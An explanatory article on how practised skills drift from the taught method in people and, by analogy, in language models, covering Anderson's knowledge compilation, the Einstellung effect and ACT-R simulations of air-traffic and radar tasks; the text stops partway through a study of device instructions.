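# How practised skills drift away from the method that was taught, in people and in language models

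## What a taught method, a practised procedure and drift are

Skill acquisition is how people get better at a task through instruction and practice. Much of it begins with spoken or written instructions, such as a driving instructor's directions, a worked page in an arithmetic book or a machine's manual. With practice, people become faster and need to pay less attention to the task, and sometimes they stop following the instructions even though they can still recite them. Psychologists have theories about how this happens and have observed it in experiments. The same question has since come up for language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from written text, which includes a great many descriptions of methods.

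Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, use changing gear in a manual car as their example of a skill that starts as a list of steps in words and later runs without reference to the list. Suppose an instructor teaches a driver to lift off the accelerator, press the clutch to the floor, move the lever, let the clutch up slowly, and accelerate. Ten years later, she presses the clutch only as far as it needs to go and is already accelerating while it comes up. When her son starts lessons and asks her how to change gear, she gives him the instructor's list, including the step of pressing the clutch to the floor.

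The taught method is the procedure as given in an instruction, a textbook or a training text, such as the instructor's list. The executed method is the steps that a person or a model actually carries out to get the result, such as what the driver does with her hands and feet. The stated method is the procedure that someone gives when asked how they do or did the task, such as what the driver tells her son. Drift is a change, over practice or training, from executing the taught method to executing another one. This driver has drifted, but her stated method has not changed. Another driver might have drifted and describe the new method accurately. A third might still follow the list exactly but be unable to describe it, which is not drift.

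### The three stages of Fitts and Posner

The best-known description of what practice does comes from the psychologist Paul Fitts, who divided skill learning into three stages in 1964 and described them again in a 1967 book with Michael Posner.

In the cognitive stage the learner is working out what to do. Wulf, in *Learning process when acquiring motor skills similar for all individuals*, describes movements as slow, abrupt and inconsistent, because learners attend to the skill step by step and try out strategies to see which work. Some talk themselves through the steps, aloud or silently, so one later researcher renamed this the verbal stage. Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, attributes the self-talk to learners at first holding the instructions as facts, which they have to keep rehearsing to retain in working memory, the small store of what is in mind at the moment.

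In the associative stage, the learner gradually finds and removes errors in their first understanding of the task. Their movements become more consistent and efficient, and parts of them run without conscious control. During this stage, the learner also stops giving themselves verbal instructions. In the autonomous stage, performance is accurate, fluent and takes little or no attention, and it often keeps improving indefinitely.

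The observation most relevant to drift is that self-instruction fades, but it is ambiguous. A driver who no longer mutters "clutch, lever, clutch" may be doing the same steps in silence, or she may have changed the steps. The three stages cannot be used to tell which, because they describe what performance looks like and how much attention it takes. In *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024) similarly criticise the scheme for describing phenomena without offering a mechanism. They also doubt that learning follows a single sequence, since a tennis player may be reasoning about her swing, fine-tuning her effort and drawing on old badminton habits all at once. *C-SMB 2.0*, a paper on how people learn sequences of key presses, calls the scheme a loose interpretation of everyday observations and of data on aimed movements.

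Posner later took part in an experiment on whether the brain goes through these stages one after another. Weible, Posner and Niell (2019), in *Differential Involvement of Three Brain Regions during Mouse Skill Learning*, trained mice to run left or right according to where a shape appeared on a screen, and used light to suppress one of three brain areas on a fifth of the trials. Suppressing the anterior cingulate cortex, which contributes to attention and deliberate control, raised errors throughout learning, and more so in the later stages. This counts against the idea that control vanishes in the autonomous stage, but it has no direct bearing on taught methods because the mice were not given verbal instructions.

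### Declarative and procedural knowledge

Declarative knowledge consists of facts a person can state, such as that the clutch goes down before the lever moves. Procedural knowledge is an ability to act, which the person may or may not be able to put into words. Gianferrara, Betts and Anderson (2021), in *Cognitive & motor skill transfer across speeds*, describe skill acquisition as a progressive shift from declarative knowledge, based on verbal instructions, to procedural knowledge, and match this shift to the three stages. Anderson calls this conversion knowledge compilation. It need not erase the facts, so a person can end up with both an instruction she can recite and an ability that practice has continued to change. This would explain the driver's answer to her son.

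The classic evidence for separating the two came from H.M., a patient who could not form lasting conscious memories after surgeons removed tissue from both his temporal lobes. He practised drawing while seeing his hand only in a mirror and improved strikingly over several sessions, without remembering that he had done the task before. Stanley and Krakauer (2013) argue in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* that neuroscientists concluded too much from this, because H.M. received verbal instructions afresh each time and so had the relevant facts whenever he needed them. Tsay and colleagues add that he may well have used deliberate strategies within a session. When researchers ask people in mirror-reversal tasks to report where they intend to aim, the reports account for over 90% of the learning.

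Stanley and Krakauer also object to the vocabulary. In their view, skilled action depends throughout on knowledge of facts, together with increasingly precise movement, and this knowledge can guide an action even when the person can't put it into words. The opponent they quote most is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared rules to training wheels that beginners need and experts have taken off. If he is right, experts have stopped following the rule, whereas on the older view they still follow it unconsciously. Both views predict that experts don't think of the rule, so asking them what they are thinking won't show which view is right. That requires finding out which steps they carry out, and the answer may well differ from skill to skill.

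### How an executed method can change

Anderson uses the sum 614 + 438 + 683 to illustrate a simple procedure. A person adds the digits in the rightmost column one at a time into a running total (4, then 12, then 15), writes the 5, carries the 1, and moves to the next column on the left. If this is the taught method, practice can change what a person does with it in several ways, some of which are better evidence of drift than others.

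With practice, a person may carry out the same steps faster. Performance on many tasks improves quickly at first and then levels off, a curve that researchers commonly describe with a power function. This speed-up does not by itself show that the person has adopted a new method. Adjusting the same steps to new conditions doesn't show this either. Gianferrara and colleagues had 80 people play a video game in which they fired at a balloon. Shots had to be between 0.5 and 1.2 seconds apart in the fast version and twice that in the slow one. Players who switched between speeds kept their skill but had to recalibrate their timing, much as a driver adjusts to a stiffer clutch.

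Steps may also merge, drop out or change places. A practised adder may see 4, 8 and 3 and get fifteen without passing through twelve, or may start each column with its largest digit. Gianferrara and colleagues describe grouping actions into larger chunks as a common result of practice that makes the actions quicker and less prone to error. Whether such a change counts as drift depends on how finely the instruction specified the steps. A pupil who skips the twelve is still following the method if the teacher asked only for the total of each column, but not if the teacher asked for every running total.

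Using a different algorithm is a clearer case of drift. The adder might work from the left, getting 1,600 from the hundreds, 120 from the tens and 15 from the units, for a total of 1,735. The answer is the same as with the taught method, but 15 is the only intermediate result the two methods share.

Practice can also lead to retrieval, which means producing an answer from memory instead of working it out. Someone who does this same sum every day will come to remember that the answer is 1,735, but this will be little help with a sum she has never seen. The taught method already uses retrieval for facts such as 4 + 8 = 12, so the change comes when memory supplies the whole answer. *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* summarises Tenison and Anderson's computer model of arithmetic practice, in which people first calculate, later retrieve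 the answer, and finally just make the correct hand movement when they recognise the problem. The model links these phases to the three stages of Fitts and Posner. On that reading, the stages are different methods used one after another, whereas Wulf's description would fit a single method that gets smoother.

Performance can also go off target while the plan stays the same. In an experiment by Mazzoni and Krakauer, which Taylor and Ivry extended, participants aimed to one side of a target, as instructed, to cancel a visual distortion. They were accurate at once, but their errors grew with further practice. Taylor and Ivry attribute this to an automatic adjustment of movement that operates independently of the strategy. They call the growing error drift, but in a looser sense than the one defined above, because the person may still be aiming exactly as instructed.

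### Four checks on a claim of drift

A claim that practice has replaced a taught method depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Is the taught method known?
2. Did early performance follow it?
3. Does later performance depart from it?
4. Did anyone record the stated method at both times?

The taught method can be hard to identify. Anderson found that instruction in subjects like geometry and algebra seldom if ever specifies a procedure directly. A textbook may list the kinds of reason that a proof can use and leave the student to work out how to choose among them. The student's performance then has no definite taught procedure to drift from.

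Early performance matters because a learner who misread the instruction never followed it. Anderson watched three high-school students begin on geometry proofs, and two of them accepted a rule if its conclusion matched the line they had to justify, without checking whether the rule's conditions held. If a researcher had first tested these students a month later, the omission would have looked like a shortcut that came with practice. What counts as "early" also needs some care, because according to *C-SMB 2.0*, people who learn a key-press sequence spend the first 10 to 20 trials just reacting to each signal as it appears.

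To show that someone has later departed from the taught method, a researcher needs evidence that distinguishes one method from another. Faster responses aren't enough, because the person may be doing the same steps more quickly. A better test is to interrupt someone halfway through an addition. A person working from the right will have the units digit, while a person working from the left will have a rough total. Errors and differences in how long each problem takes can also help distinguish the methods.

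An experiment can establish drift without recording the stated method, but it can't then show whether the explanation changed along with the practice. Theory is little help in guessing, because Tsay and colleagues make two statements that suggest different answers. They write that people may be unable to verbalise a strategy once it is completely stored in long-term memory, but also that people can report a well-practised policy when they retrieve it, particularly if they have enough time. Asking people to report their method also carries a risk, because attention to the steps of a practised skill can disrupt the performance that the researcher wants to measure.

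### Terms for language models

A language model is a large network of arithmetic operations. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, and current models have billions of them. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in the text so far and produces the next token. Software then adds that token to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting the weights little by little so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. These steps can be part of the executed method, because each later forward pass takes them as input. But every pass also involves computation that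 is not written down, so the chain of thought may be an incomplete or even misleading record of that method.

A model can receive an instruction through its prompt or its training text. If a user puts the instruction in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input, it is present in every forward pass of that exchange, like a card that a learner keeps on the table, and it leaves the weights unchanged. If the instruction is in the training text, the model no longer has that text in front of it after training and keeps only whatever change the text made to the weights. That change may enable the model to reproduce the instruction, carry it out, do both or do neither. For a model, then, declarative knowledge can only mean that it produces the right statement in response to a question, and procedural knowledge that it performs the task. Training is the nearest counterpart to human practice,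 and it is convenient for research because developers can save copies of the weights at intervals. A researcher can then give an early copy and a late one the same problem and the same question about method, and compare them side by side.

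## How ACT compiles a geometry postulate and a telephone number into procedures

Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed his account of knowledge compilation partly by listening to high-school students think aloud over geometry exercises. One student had just read in his textbook about the side-angle-side postulate, under which two triangles are congruent (the same shape and size) if two sides of one and the angle between them match the corresponding parts of the other.

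The first exercise that needed the postulate showed two triangles, RSJ and RSK, that shared the side RS. The student was given that JS and KS were equal and that angles 1 and 2 were right angles. He suspected early on that the side-angle-side postulate was relevant, but he took a long time to fit it to the figure. He read out the part about two sides and the included angle, and found the sides JS and KS. He saw that RS would match itself, wondered where the right angles fitted in, and went back to the book to "check it one more time". He decided that the postulate applied only after going through the angles and both pairs of sides again.

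He then did four more problems, two with side-angle-side and two with the side-side-side postulate, before he came to triangles ABK and DCK. This time he said he would guess "right off the top of my head". He named one pair of angles and said the exercise was meant to use side-angle-side.

Anderson treats three differences between the two attempts as the signs of knowledge compilation. The student was much faster on the second attempt. He no longer recited the postulate, which suggests that he was no longer calling its wording into working memory. He also seemed to match the postulate to the figure in a single step, where before he had identified each part separately.

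This evidence comes from one student and a handful of problems, and the student called his later answer a guess. The exercises came straight after a section on side-angle-side and side-side-side, so he had two obvious postulates to choose from, and the problem gave him a pair of equal angles. All three signs would look the same whether he matched every part of the postulate at once or just noticed the angles and picked the postulate with "angle" in its name. The second would depart from the taught method, because the postulate requires the angle to lie between the two sides.

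### Why instructions start out as facts

ACT is Anderson's theory of how people think and learn, parts of which he also ran as computer simulations. In ACT, procedural knowledge consists of production rules, which are if-then rules that fire (take effect) when their condition matches the contents of working memory. One such rule is "IF the goal is to form the plural of a noun, THEN say the noun plus 's'." A more specific rule changes "man" to "men", and it normally takes precedence over the general one. Facts affect behaviour only when a rule uses them.

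According to the theory, someone who reads a new instruction acquires only facts. They then act on these facts by applying general rules they already have, such as rules for working down a list. A student justifying a line in a proof, for instance, works through the textbook's list of acceptable kinds of reason, trying "given" first, then "definition", and so on. Anderson calls this interpretation, by analogy with software that carries out a program as it reads it.

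A learner does not yet know which rules will be useful, so turning an instruction into rules immediately may not be more efficient. A student may know that line segments are congruent if and only if they have equal lengths, but he is unlikely to foresee that he will need a rule for going from the congruence of two segments in one line of a proof to their equal lengths in the next.

Converting facts directly into production rules would also be dangerous, because rules control behaviour. Anderson imagines telling a gullible child that if you want something, you can assume it has happened. As a production rule, this would make the child treat every goal as achieved as soon as they adopted it, so they would never try to do anything. Stored as a fact, it would do little harm, because the child would soon notice that it was false and disregard it. Earlier versions of ACT allowed direct conversion.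 Critics objected that this made the model too powerful to be human, because it could learn any new procedure at once, and Anderson came to agree.

Interpretation is flexible but slow, because the person has to keep retrieving facts from long-term memory and general rules work in very small steps. The facts also take up working memory while the person applies the rules to them. Anderson saw students repeatedly lose intermediate results and have to work them out again, and he attributes much of their slowness and many of their errors to this. The side-angle-side postulate shows how much a student has to hold in memory. In a longer 1981 version of the paper, Anderson represents it as twelve statements. Eight describe which sides and angles belong to which triangle, three give the required matches, and one gives the conclusion.

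### Composition and proceduralization

Knowledge compilation reduces these demands in two ways. Composition merges rules that fire one after another. Proceduralization writes a retrieved fact into a rule, so the person no longer has to retrieve it. David Neves and Anderson described the technical details in a chapter of Anderson's *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981). ACT-R, a later version of the theory, does both in one step called production compilation.

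Anderson illustrates them with someone dialling a telephone number. At first the person uses two general rules:

- IF the goal is to dial a telephone number, and *x* is its first digit, THEN dial *x*.
- IF the goal is to dial a telephone number, and you have just dialled *x*, and *y* comes after *x* in the number, THEN dial *y*.

The letters *x* and *y* are variables, so these rules will dial any number that the person is holding in working memory. Because the rules fire in succession, composition merges them:

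- IF the goal is to dial a telephone number, and *x* is its first digit, and *y* comes after *x*, THEN dial *x* and then *y*.

The condition "you have just dialled *x*" is missing from the new rule. The 1981 version of the paper gives the general method. If the rules IF A THEN B and IF C THEN D fire one after the other, they are composed into IF A and (C − B) THEN B and D, where C − B is the set of conditions in C that action B has not already satisfied. Here, dialling *x* is action B, so the new rule does not need to test for it.

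The merged rule still requires the person to hold the number in mind. Suppose she often calls Mary, whose number is 432-2815. Each time, *x* is 4 and *y* is 3. Proceduralization puts these digits in place of the variables and removes the conditions whose only purpose was to look them up:

- IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 4 and then 3.

With more calls, composition and proceduralization add the remaining digits:

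- IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 432-2815.

She can now dial without keeping the number in working memory, which leaves room for another task. But the new rule works only for Mary's number, while the original pair of rules worked for any number.

Anderson applies the same process to the side-angle-side postulate. Three of the rules that a student uses to start matching the postulate to a figure contain 16 clauses and 15 variables between them. Composition combines them into one rule with 11 clauses, six of them conditions, and 11 variables. Writing the postulate into the rule reduces the six conditions to two. If this continues, the student ends up with a single rule that matches the two triangles with their sides and angles, and sets the goals of proving two pairs of sides and one pair of angles congruent. The rule still requires the angle to lie between the sides. So if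 the student with triangles ABK and DCK was going only by the presence of an angle, compiling the full postulate was not the cause.

### How quickly the steps disappear

Suppose that *N* rules fire when a person first does a problem, and that each round of composition leaves a proportion *a* of them. After *n* rounds, the expected number is

*N* × *a*ⁿ.

If every rule merges with a neighbour, *a* is one half, and a procedure of 16 steps shrinks to 8, 4, 2 and then 1 over four rounds. If some pairs fail to merge and *a* is 0.75, about five steps remain after four rounds. The formula gives the number of rules that fire during a problem, not the number in memory, where ACT keeps the old rules alongside the new ones.

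Working memory limits how far rules can be merged. A rule fires only if everything in its condition is in working memory at once, and merged rules tend to have longer conditions. Anderson assumes that each round of merging multiplies the amount of working memory required, while practice increases the amount available more slowly. He concludes that the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of practice. If each new round took four times as much total practice as the one before, the 16 steps would fall to 8 after 4 problems, 4 after 16 and 2 after 64. The number of steps would then be a power function of practice, like the usual speed-up curve.

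Neves and Anderson tested this with an invented system of logic. Three people gave reasons for each line of ten-line proofs, using nine postulates. They could see only the current line and had to ask a computer to display any earlier line, given fact or postulate they wanted, so their requests roughly traced their method. The first proof took about 25 minutes. After 90 proofs, or around ten hours of practice, they often needed less than two minutes. The number of requests fell in proportion to practice raised to the power −0.346, and the time between requests in proportion to practice raised to the power −0.198. These rates imply that the ninetieth proof took about a fifth as many requests as the first, at intervals about two-fifths as long.

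These people were therefore dropping steps as well as speeding up the remaining ones, though the evidence is indirect. Anderson has to assume that the number of rules firing per request stays constant, and he accepts that someone could challenge this. A person who has memorised a postulate no longer asks to see it, but may still be going through it silently, word by word.

### What compilation implies for drift

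Anderson holds that compilation does not really change what a person does, apart from altering which rule takes precedence. It works only on sequences that have already succeeded, so the compiled rule gives the same result on the cases the person has practised. After compilation, a person dialling Mary's number is still following an instruction to dial it, but has drifted from an instruction to look up each digit before pressing it.

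The result can also change outside the practised cases. Suppose Mary gets a new number. Her friend learns it as a fact and can tell it to anyone who asks, but the compiled rule still contains the old digits. ACT would predict that the friend will sometimes dial the old number. She can correct herself because she still has the general rules for dialling one digit at a time.

Compilation can also remove safety checks. A person interpreting an instruction to pull a lever can stop to consider whether pulling it now would have unwanted consequences. Once the pull is part of a compiled sequence, many such checks are gone. Anderson thinks this is one reason for people to compile gradually, since they can notice a missing check while they are still monitoring some of the steps. He connects this to the folk wisdom that most errors in a skill such as flying happen at intermediate levels, but he gives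 no data.

Anderson (1982) is explicit that forming a procedure does not require losing the fact it came from. He mentions that he knew certain telephone numbers only as procedures for dialling them, but he thinks that in the few reported cases of such loss, people had probably stopped using the fact and forgotten it. A driving instructor who recites the steps to pupils every day should therefore remember them, however much his own driving has changed. Compilation also doesn't produce a new fact that describes the compiled rule, so someone whose method has changed may have to watch herself use it to describe what she does now.

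### When a practised method crowds out a shorter one

The exception about precedence can change which method a person uses. Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), a blog post, describes one in which jugs A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. Several more puzzles have the same solution, B − A − 2C.

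People are then given a puzzle that has a shortcut. *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a Japanese study of how one faculty's students answered the same problem over 15 years, gives an example with jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised formula works, but so does filling the 23-unit jug and pouring off 3 units. People who have practised the long method tend to keep using it. This is called the Einstellung effect, from a German word that psychologists usually translate in this context as "mental set".

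People become fixed on a particular sequence of subtractions and overlook simpler ones, such as 23 − 3. Anderson points out that a stronger habit of subtracting cannot fully explain this, because 23 − 3 is also a subtraction. Composition explains it because it turns the sequence into a single rule, which practice can then strengthen as a unit.

He illustrates the change in precedence with geometry problems, also from Luchins. People did a series of proofs in which they had to show that two triangles were congruent to prove that two angles were equal. They then got a problem in which the angles lay opposite each other where two lines crossed. Such angles are always equal, so the proof takes one step, but people who had just done the series still went through congruent triangles. People without that practice were much more likely to use the short proof.

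In ACT, the rule for crossing lines takes precedence at first because it applies only to angles in that position, while the rule that begins the triangle proof applies to any two angles. But composition merges the triangle rules into one rule with many conditions, such as three pairs of equal sides. Neither rule is then a special case of the other, so ACT chooses the stronger one, which is the triangle rule because it was recently practised.

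The Einstellung effect is a change in the method people use, but it counts as drift only if someone had taught them the shorter method or told them to look for it. In the water puzzles, solvers may well have found the long method on their own. Their answers are also weaker evidence of their steps than one might expect. In *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set*, Sovansky Winter and Ohlsson note that researchers don't clearly agree on which strategies people use in these puzzles. They identified several, and found that mental set was related to how specific the strategy was.

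Earlier attempts to prevent or weaken the effect were mostly ineffective, according to an excerpt from a later paper by Luchins on the website of the software company Psychology Software Tools. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that more practice on the initial puzzles made later performance worse, as one would expect if using the long procedure strengthens it.

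Half a dozen puzzles are enough to produce a strong Einstellung effect, but proceduralization seems to take much longer. In the Sternberg task, people memorise a few letters and then decide whether a letter they see is one of them. They are slower when the set is larger, which makes sense if they need to keep the whole set in working memory. With practice on the same set, its size matters less and less. Anderson proposes that they acquire rules such as IF the letter is an A, THEN say yes, which don't require them to keep the set in mind. The general rules remain, and whichever rule is fastest determines the answer. This change takes hundreds of trials, so he infers that people are slow to commit to rules for particular cases.

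Anderson acknowledges that these findings have other explanations. Instance theory, for example, attributes such changes to memories of individual cases. In support of his own account, he argues that he and Neves designed its mechanisms to explain how students get faster at geometry, and that the mechanisms turned out to fit these other results too.

### Tuning after compilation

Compiled rules keep changing through a process Anderson calls tuning, which can move them further from the instruction. His examples of tuning come from language learning, where there may be no instruction to depart from, but he holds that the same processes operate in geometry.

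Generalization builds a broader rule from what two narrower ones have in common. Suppose a learner has one rule that produces "chases" when a dog chases some cats, and another that produces "scratches" when a cat scratches some dogs. The generalized rule adds "s" to any verb if the subject is singular and the object is plural. The rule in a grammar book depends on the subject and the tense. The learner's rule leaves out tense, so it will go wrong in the past tense. It also includes a useless test of the object, because the object was plural in both examples.

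Discrimination makes a rule narrower. ACT compares a case where the rule worked with one where it failed, picks a difference between them, and adds it as a condition. It picks partly at random, so it may choose whether the object is singular or plural when what mattered was whether the subject is. The resulting rule can block a correct one until further feedback corrects the problem.

Strengthening then determines which of the competing rules tends to be applied. In the version of ACT that Anderson describes, a new rule starts with a strength of 0.1 and gains 0.025 each time it fires. Negative feedback removes a fixed proportion of a rule's strength, so a well-practised rule loses far more from it than it gains from one success. But if a rule fires and no feedback follows, the firing counts as a success.

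Practice can therefore strengthen a faulty shortcut. The geometry students who never checked whether a rule's conditions held had no trouble with the second line of their first proof, because matching the conclusion was enough to find the right reason. The mistake appeared only on later lines, when one of them justified an equation by the substitution principle because that principle also ends in an equation. In ACT, a production rule without the check would gain strength from every line on which it happened to give the right answer, and lose strength only when the student found out that an answer was wrong.

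## Learning to operate equipment from written instructions

Anderson later abandoned knowledge compilation in its original form. *Production Compilation* (Taatgen and Lee, 2003) reports that the original mechanism had too little evidence to support it and gave simulations too many chances to learn faulty rules, some of which sent them into endless loops. Niels Taatgen of the University of Groningen developed its replacement, production compilation, with Anderson. Taatgen and Frank Lee then tested the new mechanism on a simulated air-traffic-control task that people learn from written instructions.

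Production compilation merges two rules that have fired in sequence into one. If the first rule requested a fact from memory and the second used it, the new rule contains the fact and no longer makes the request. This combines composition and proceduralization in one mechanism. ACT-R also allows each rule at most one request to memory, which keeps merged rules small. For instance, someone adding three numbers needs to retrieve the sum of the first two, then the sum of that result and the third. The older mechanism could merge these steps into a rule that adds any three numbers, which people generally can't do in one step even after a lot of practice. Production compilation can only produce a rule for particular numbers, such as one that gives 6 when the numbers are 1, 2 and 3. It therefore predicts that people learn such rules only for sums they meet often.

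### One air-traffic instruction, step by step

In the air-traffic task, players take planes from a queue, keep them in one of three holding levels, and land them from the lowest, Hold Level 1. They earn 50 points for each landing, lose 10 for breaking a rule, and lose 100 for letting a plane run out of fuel. A new plane joins the queue about every seven seconds.

Taatgen and Lee's simulation starts with the instructions stored as facts. Two of them are that landing a plane begins with looking at Hold Level 1, and that Hold Level 1 is at the bottom left of the screen. The simulation has no rules specific to air traffic. It acts on the facts with general rules that would serve for any task:

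- IF you have a task to do, THEN recall its next instruction.
- IF the instruction is to look at a place, THEN recall where that place is.
- IF you have recalled a location, THEN move your eyes to it.

When the first two rules fire in sequence, the instruction that passes between them goes into a new rule:

- IF you have to land a plane, THEN recall where Hold Level 1 is.

This rule can in turn merge with the one that moves the eyes, which writes in the location as well:

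- IF you have to land a plane, THEN move your eyes to the bottom left of the screen.

The simulation now looks at the right place without retrieving either fact. An observer would see the same eye movement as before, only sooner, so this is not yet drift. But the new rule can go out of date, like the compiled rule for dialling Mary's number, and would do so if someone moved Hold Level 1.

Other merged rules change the timing of the steps. The instructions for landing a plane on the long runway include pressing Enter to select the plane and then checking the wind direction. After practice, the simulation uses one rule that presses Enter and moves the eyes to the wind display at the same time, instead of finishing the first step before starting the second.

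Compiled rules can also include what a player has learned from experience. The written rules allow a DC-10 to use the short runway only if the runway is not icy and the wind is below 40 knots. If a player lands a DC-10 there and remembers this success when the next DC-10 arrives, compilation could produce the rule "IF you have to land a DC-10, THEN use the short runway", which ignores the weather. Taatgen and Lee attribute this kind of error to the strategy of reusing old successes and not to compilation itself.

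Their simulation did not learn from its landings in this way. *A model of individual differences in skill acquisition* (Taatgen, 2002) describes an earlier one that did. That simulation easily learned that 747s may never use the short runway and that propeller planes always may, but it had trouble with DC-10s and 727s, for which the answer depends on the weather. However, Taatgen assumed that it had not memorised the runway rules and had to rediscover them by trial and error. Its mistakes don't count as drift, because it had never followed the written rules.

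### How the simulation's learning curves compare with people's

Taatgen and Lee compared their simulation with 65 undergraduates over the first ten trials of the task, each lasting ten minutes. They left all of ACT-R's adjustable settings at their default values rather than tuning them to match the data. The number of planes landed rose with practice in much the same way for both, with an *r*² of 0.97. An *r*² of 1 would mean that the two curves rose and fell exactly in step, though one could still be higher than the other. The *r*² was 0.98 for the time taken to land a plane and 0.91 for the time taken to fetch one from the queue.

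The simulation did better than people at first, probably because it started with all the knowledge the task required, while people still had to learn things such as where items were on the screen. But the simulation was much slower than people at moving planes between holding levels, because it always checked first whether a landing was possible. The fit was weaker for individual keystrokes, at 0.87, and Taatgen later wrote that the simulation could not capture performance at this level. People chose a plane and pressed keys at the same time, while the simulation finished planning before it acted.

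These curves are good evidence about speed but weaker evidence about method. The simulation closely matched people's averages even though it used one strategy throughout, while they used several and sometimes switched during the task. A close match therefore can't establish that any particular person followed the simulated steps.

The simulation followed the same instructions throughout, but the order in which it fetched and landed planes changed as it got faster. In the first few trials it fetched a plane, landed it and then fetched another. Later it could fetch planes faster than it could land them, so they accumulated in Hold Level 1 and it landed them as runways became free. Other researchers had seen both patterns in people. A researcher who looked only at the order of fetching and landing might wrongly conclude that the simulation had stopped following its instructions.

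### Steps that change places at a radar console

A recipe for tea might say to boil the water and then put the leaves in the pot, but most people would put the leaves in while the water heats. A strict list of steps is therefore a poor description of skilled performance. A simulation that retrieves one instruction at a time, each prompted by the one before, would not overlap the two steps. Taatgen (2005), in *Modeling Parallelization and Flexibility Improvements in Skill Acquisition*, tried to explain how practice lets people do this.

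He used CMU-ASP, a simplified simulation of a ship's radar console. The operator clicks on an unidentified plane, works out what it is from its speed and altitude or its radar signal, and enters the answer with eight key presses. Labels along the bottom of the screen show what each function key currently does, and they change as the operator moves through the menus.

Taatgen's simulation begins by carrying out its instructions in order, because completing one makes the next easier to recall. But the order is only a tendency, and the compiled rules don't include it. For example, the instructions say to find a plane and then click on it. Clicking requires a hand on the mouse, so at first the hand moves there only after the eyes have found a plane. Compilation yields a rule that doesn't mention having found one:

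- IF the goal is to find and click a plane, and your hand is not on the mouse, THEN move your hand to the mouse.

This rule can fire as soon as the search begins. The simulation can then look at several planes while its hand is moving, and it clicks on the best one found so far. Taatgen proposes that people generally try to keep track of their place in a procedure as little as possible and let what they see prompt the next step. He calls this the minimal control principle.

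A taught step can also disappear. To press the key for "Track Manager", the simulation first finds the label on the screen and then works out which key is below it. With practice, it has stored the label's position, which is enough to identify the key as F6, so it can press F6 before its simulated gaze reaches the label. Eventually it skips the rest of the search.

Compiled rules take over slowly. ACT-R gives each rule a utility, an estimate of how well it works that takes into account how long it needs, and usually chooses the rule with the highest utility. The utility of a new rule combines an inherited value, *P*, with the average result of using the rule, *E*:

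utility = (10 × *P* + *n* × *E*) / (10 + *n*),

where *n* is the number of times the rule has been used. In one of Taatgen's examples, *P* starts at −20, while the older rule has a utility of 10. Each time the older rule leads to the same merger again, *P* moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 10. The new rule starts to win occasionally after about 100 repetitions, and after about 150 it wins around 95% of the time. It saves only a tenth of a second. The older rule never disappears, so the simulation may still go back to the instruction from time to time.

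Human data are available for part of this account. In the experiment, 16 people worked through 20 six-minute scenarios over two days. With practice, they classified more planes and spent less time on each part of the task, as the simulation did. They also chose planes worth more points, with the average value of the first five in each scenario rising steadily for both the people and the simulation.

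Taatgen shows the new order of steps only in his simulation, through traces of which rule fired when. He has no matching record of when people's hands left the keyboard or how many planes they had looked at by then. The timings also don't favour his account over a simpler one. An earlier simulation by Anderson and colleagues followed its instructions in a strict order, and Taatgen acknowledges that his own fits the overall results no better. His best evidence is that people's choices improved, which is consistent with looking at more planes while the hand is moving. But people may also have chosen better because the rest of the task had become easier, leaving them more attention for the choice.

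The improvement in choices is also hard to count as evidence of drift, because it brought people closer to their instructions, which told them to prioritise planes that were fast, near the ship or heading towards it. Beginners seem to have made little effort to do this, and started doing it only with practice.

The simulation also developed different habits on different runs. On one run it typed with both hands, and on another it typed with only the left and kept the right on the mouse. No style was clearly better. The choice was random at first, but whichever style it compiled first became faster and so more likely to be chosen again. Two people with the same manual might settle into different methods in a similar way, though Taatgen reports no data on people's hand movements for comparison.

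### When the instructions are only a list

A learner can safely reorder steps only if they know which ones depend on each other. Moving a hand to a mouse, for example, obviously doesn't have to wait until the eyes are free. But if the purpose of each step is hidden, Taatgen argues, the learner can only compile the steps in the order given, and will become faster but not more flexible. His examples are programming video recorders and operating the flight management systems of modern aircraft.

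In *The Acquisition of Robust and Flexible Cognitive Skills*, Taatgen, Huss and colleagues (2008) compared two kinds of written instructions for a simulated flight management system, the computer into which pilots enter their route. They gave 15 students numbered lists of steps adapted from an airline's training programme. Another 16 got instructions that also explained when each action applies and what it does. For example, one step in the list is to press the LEGS key. In the fuller instructions, the step is to press it if the route needs changing and the LEGS page is not already on the screen.

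Both groups did well on problems they could solve by following the procedure literally, with 90.4% correct for the list group and 93.8% for the other. On problems with a complication that the instructions didn't cover, the list group got 70.4% correct and the other group got 89.9%. The list group was also slower overall.

People were taught to check the new route on a map before making a change final, but this step was easy to skip because nothing on the screen prompted it and the change went through without it. Taatgen reports on his website that people with the list made the check in 46% of trials, compared with 71% for people with an extended version of the fuller instructions. These are averages, so they don't show whether people made the check at first and later dropped it, as drift would require, or often left it out from the start.

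### Shortcuts that come from knowing how a device works

An explanation of a device can also help people find a shorter procedure than the one they learned. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people ten procedures for making a light flash on a small panel of switches, buttons and lights. Some of the procedures were for when the panel malfunctioned. Half the people learned the procedures by rote. The others first learned that the panel controlled a "phaser bank" on the starship Enterprise, and that power passed through an energy booster into two accumulators, and from one of these to the phasers.

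Kieras and Bovair designed four of the procedures to be inefficient. When the booster was broken, for instance, the taught procedure was to switch on the power, select an accumulator and press the firing button before reporting a fault. But the booster's indicator light stayed off when the power was switched on, so someone who knew that all the power went through the booster could work out that the panel would not fire and report the fault immediately.

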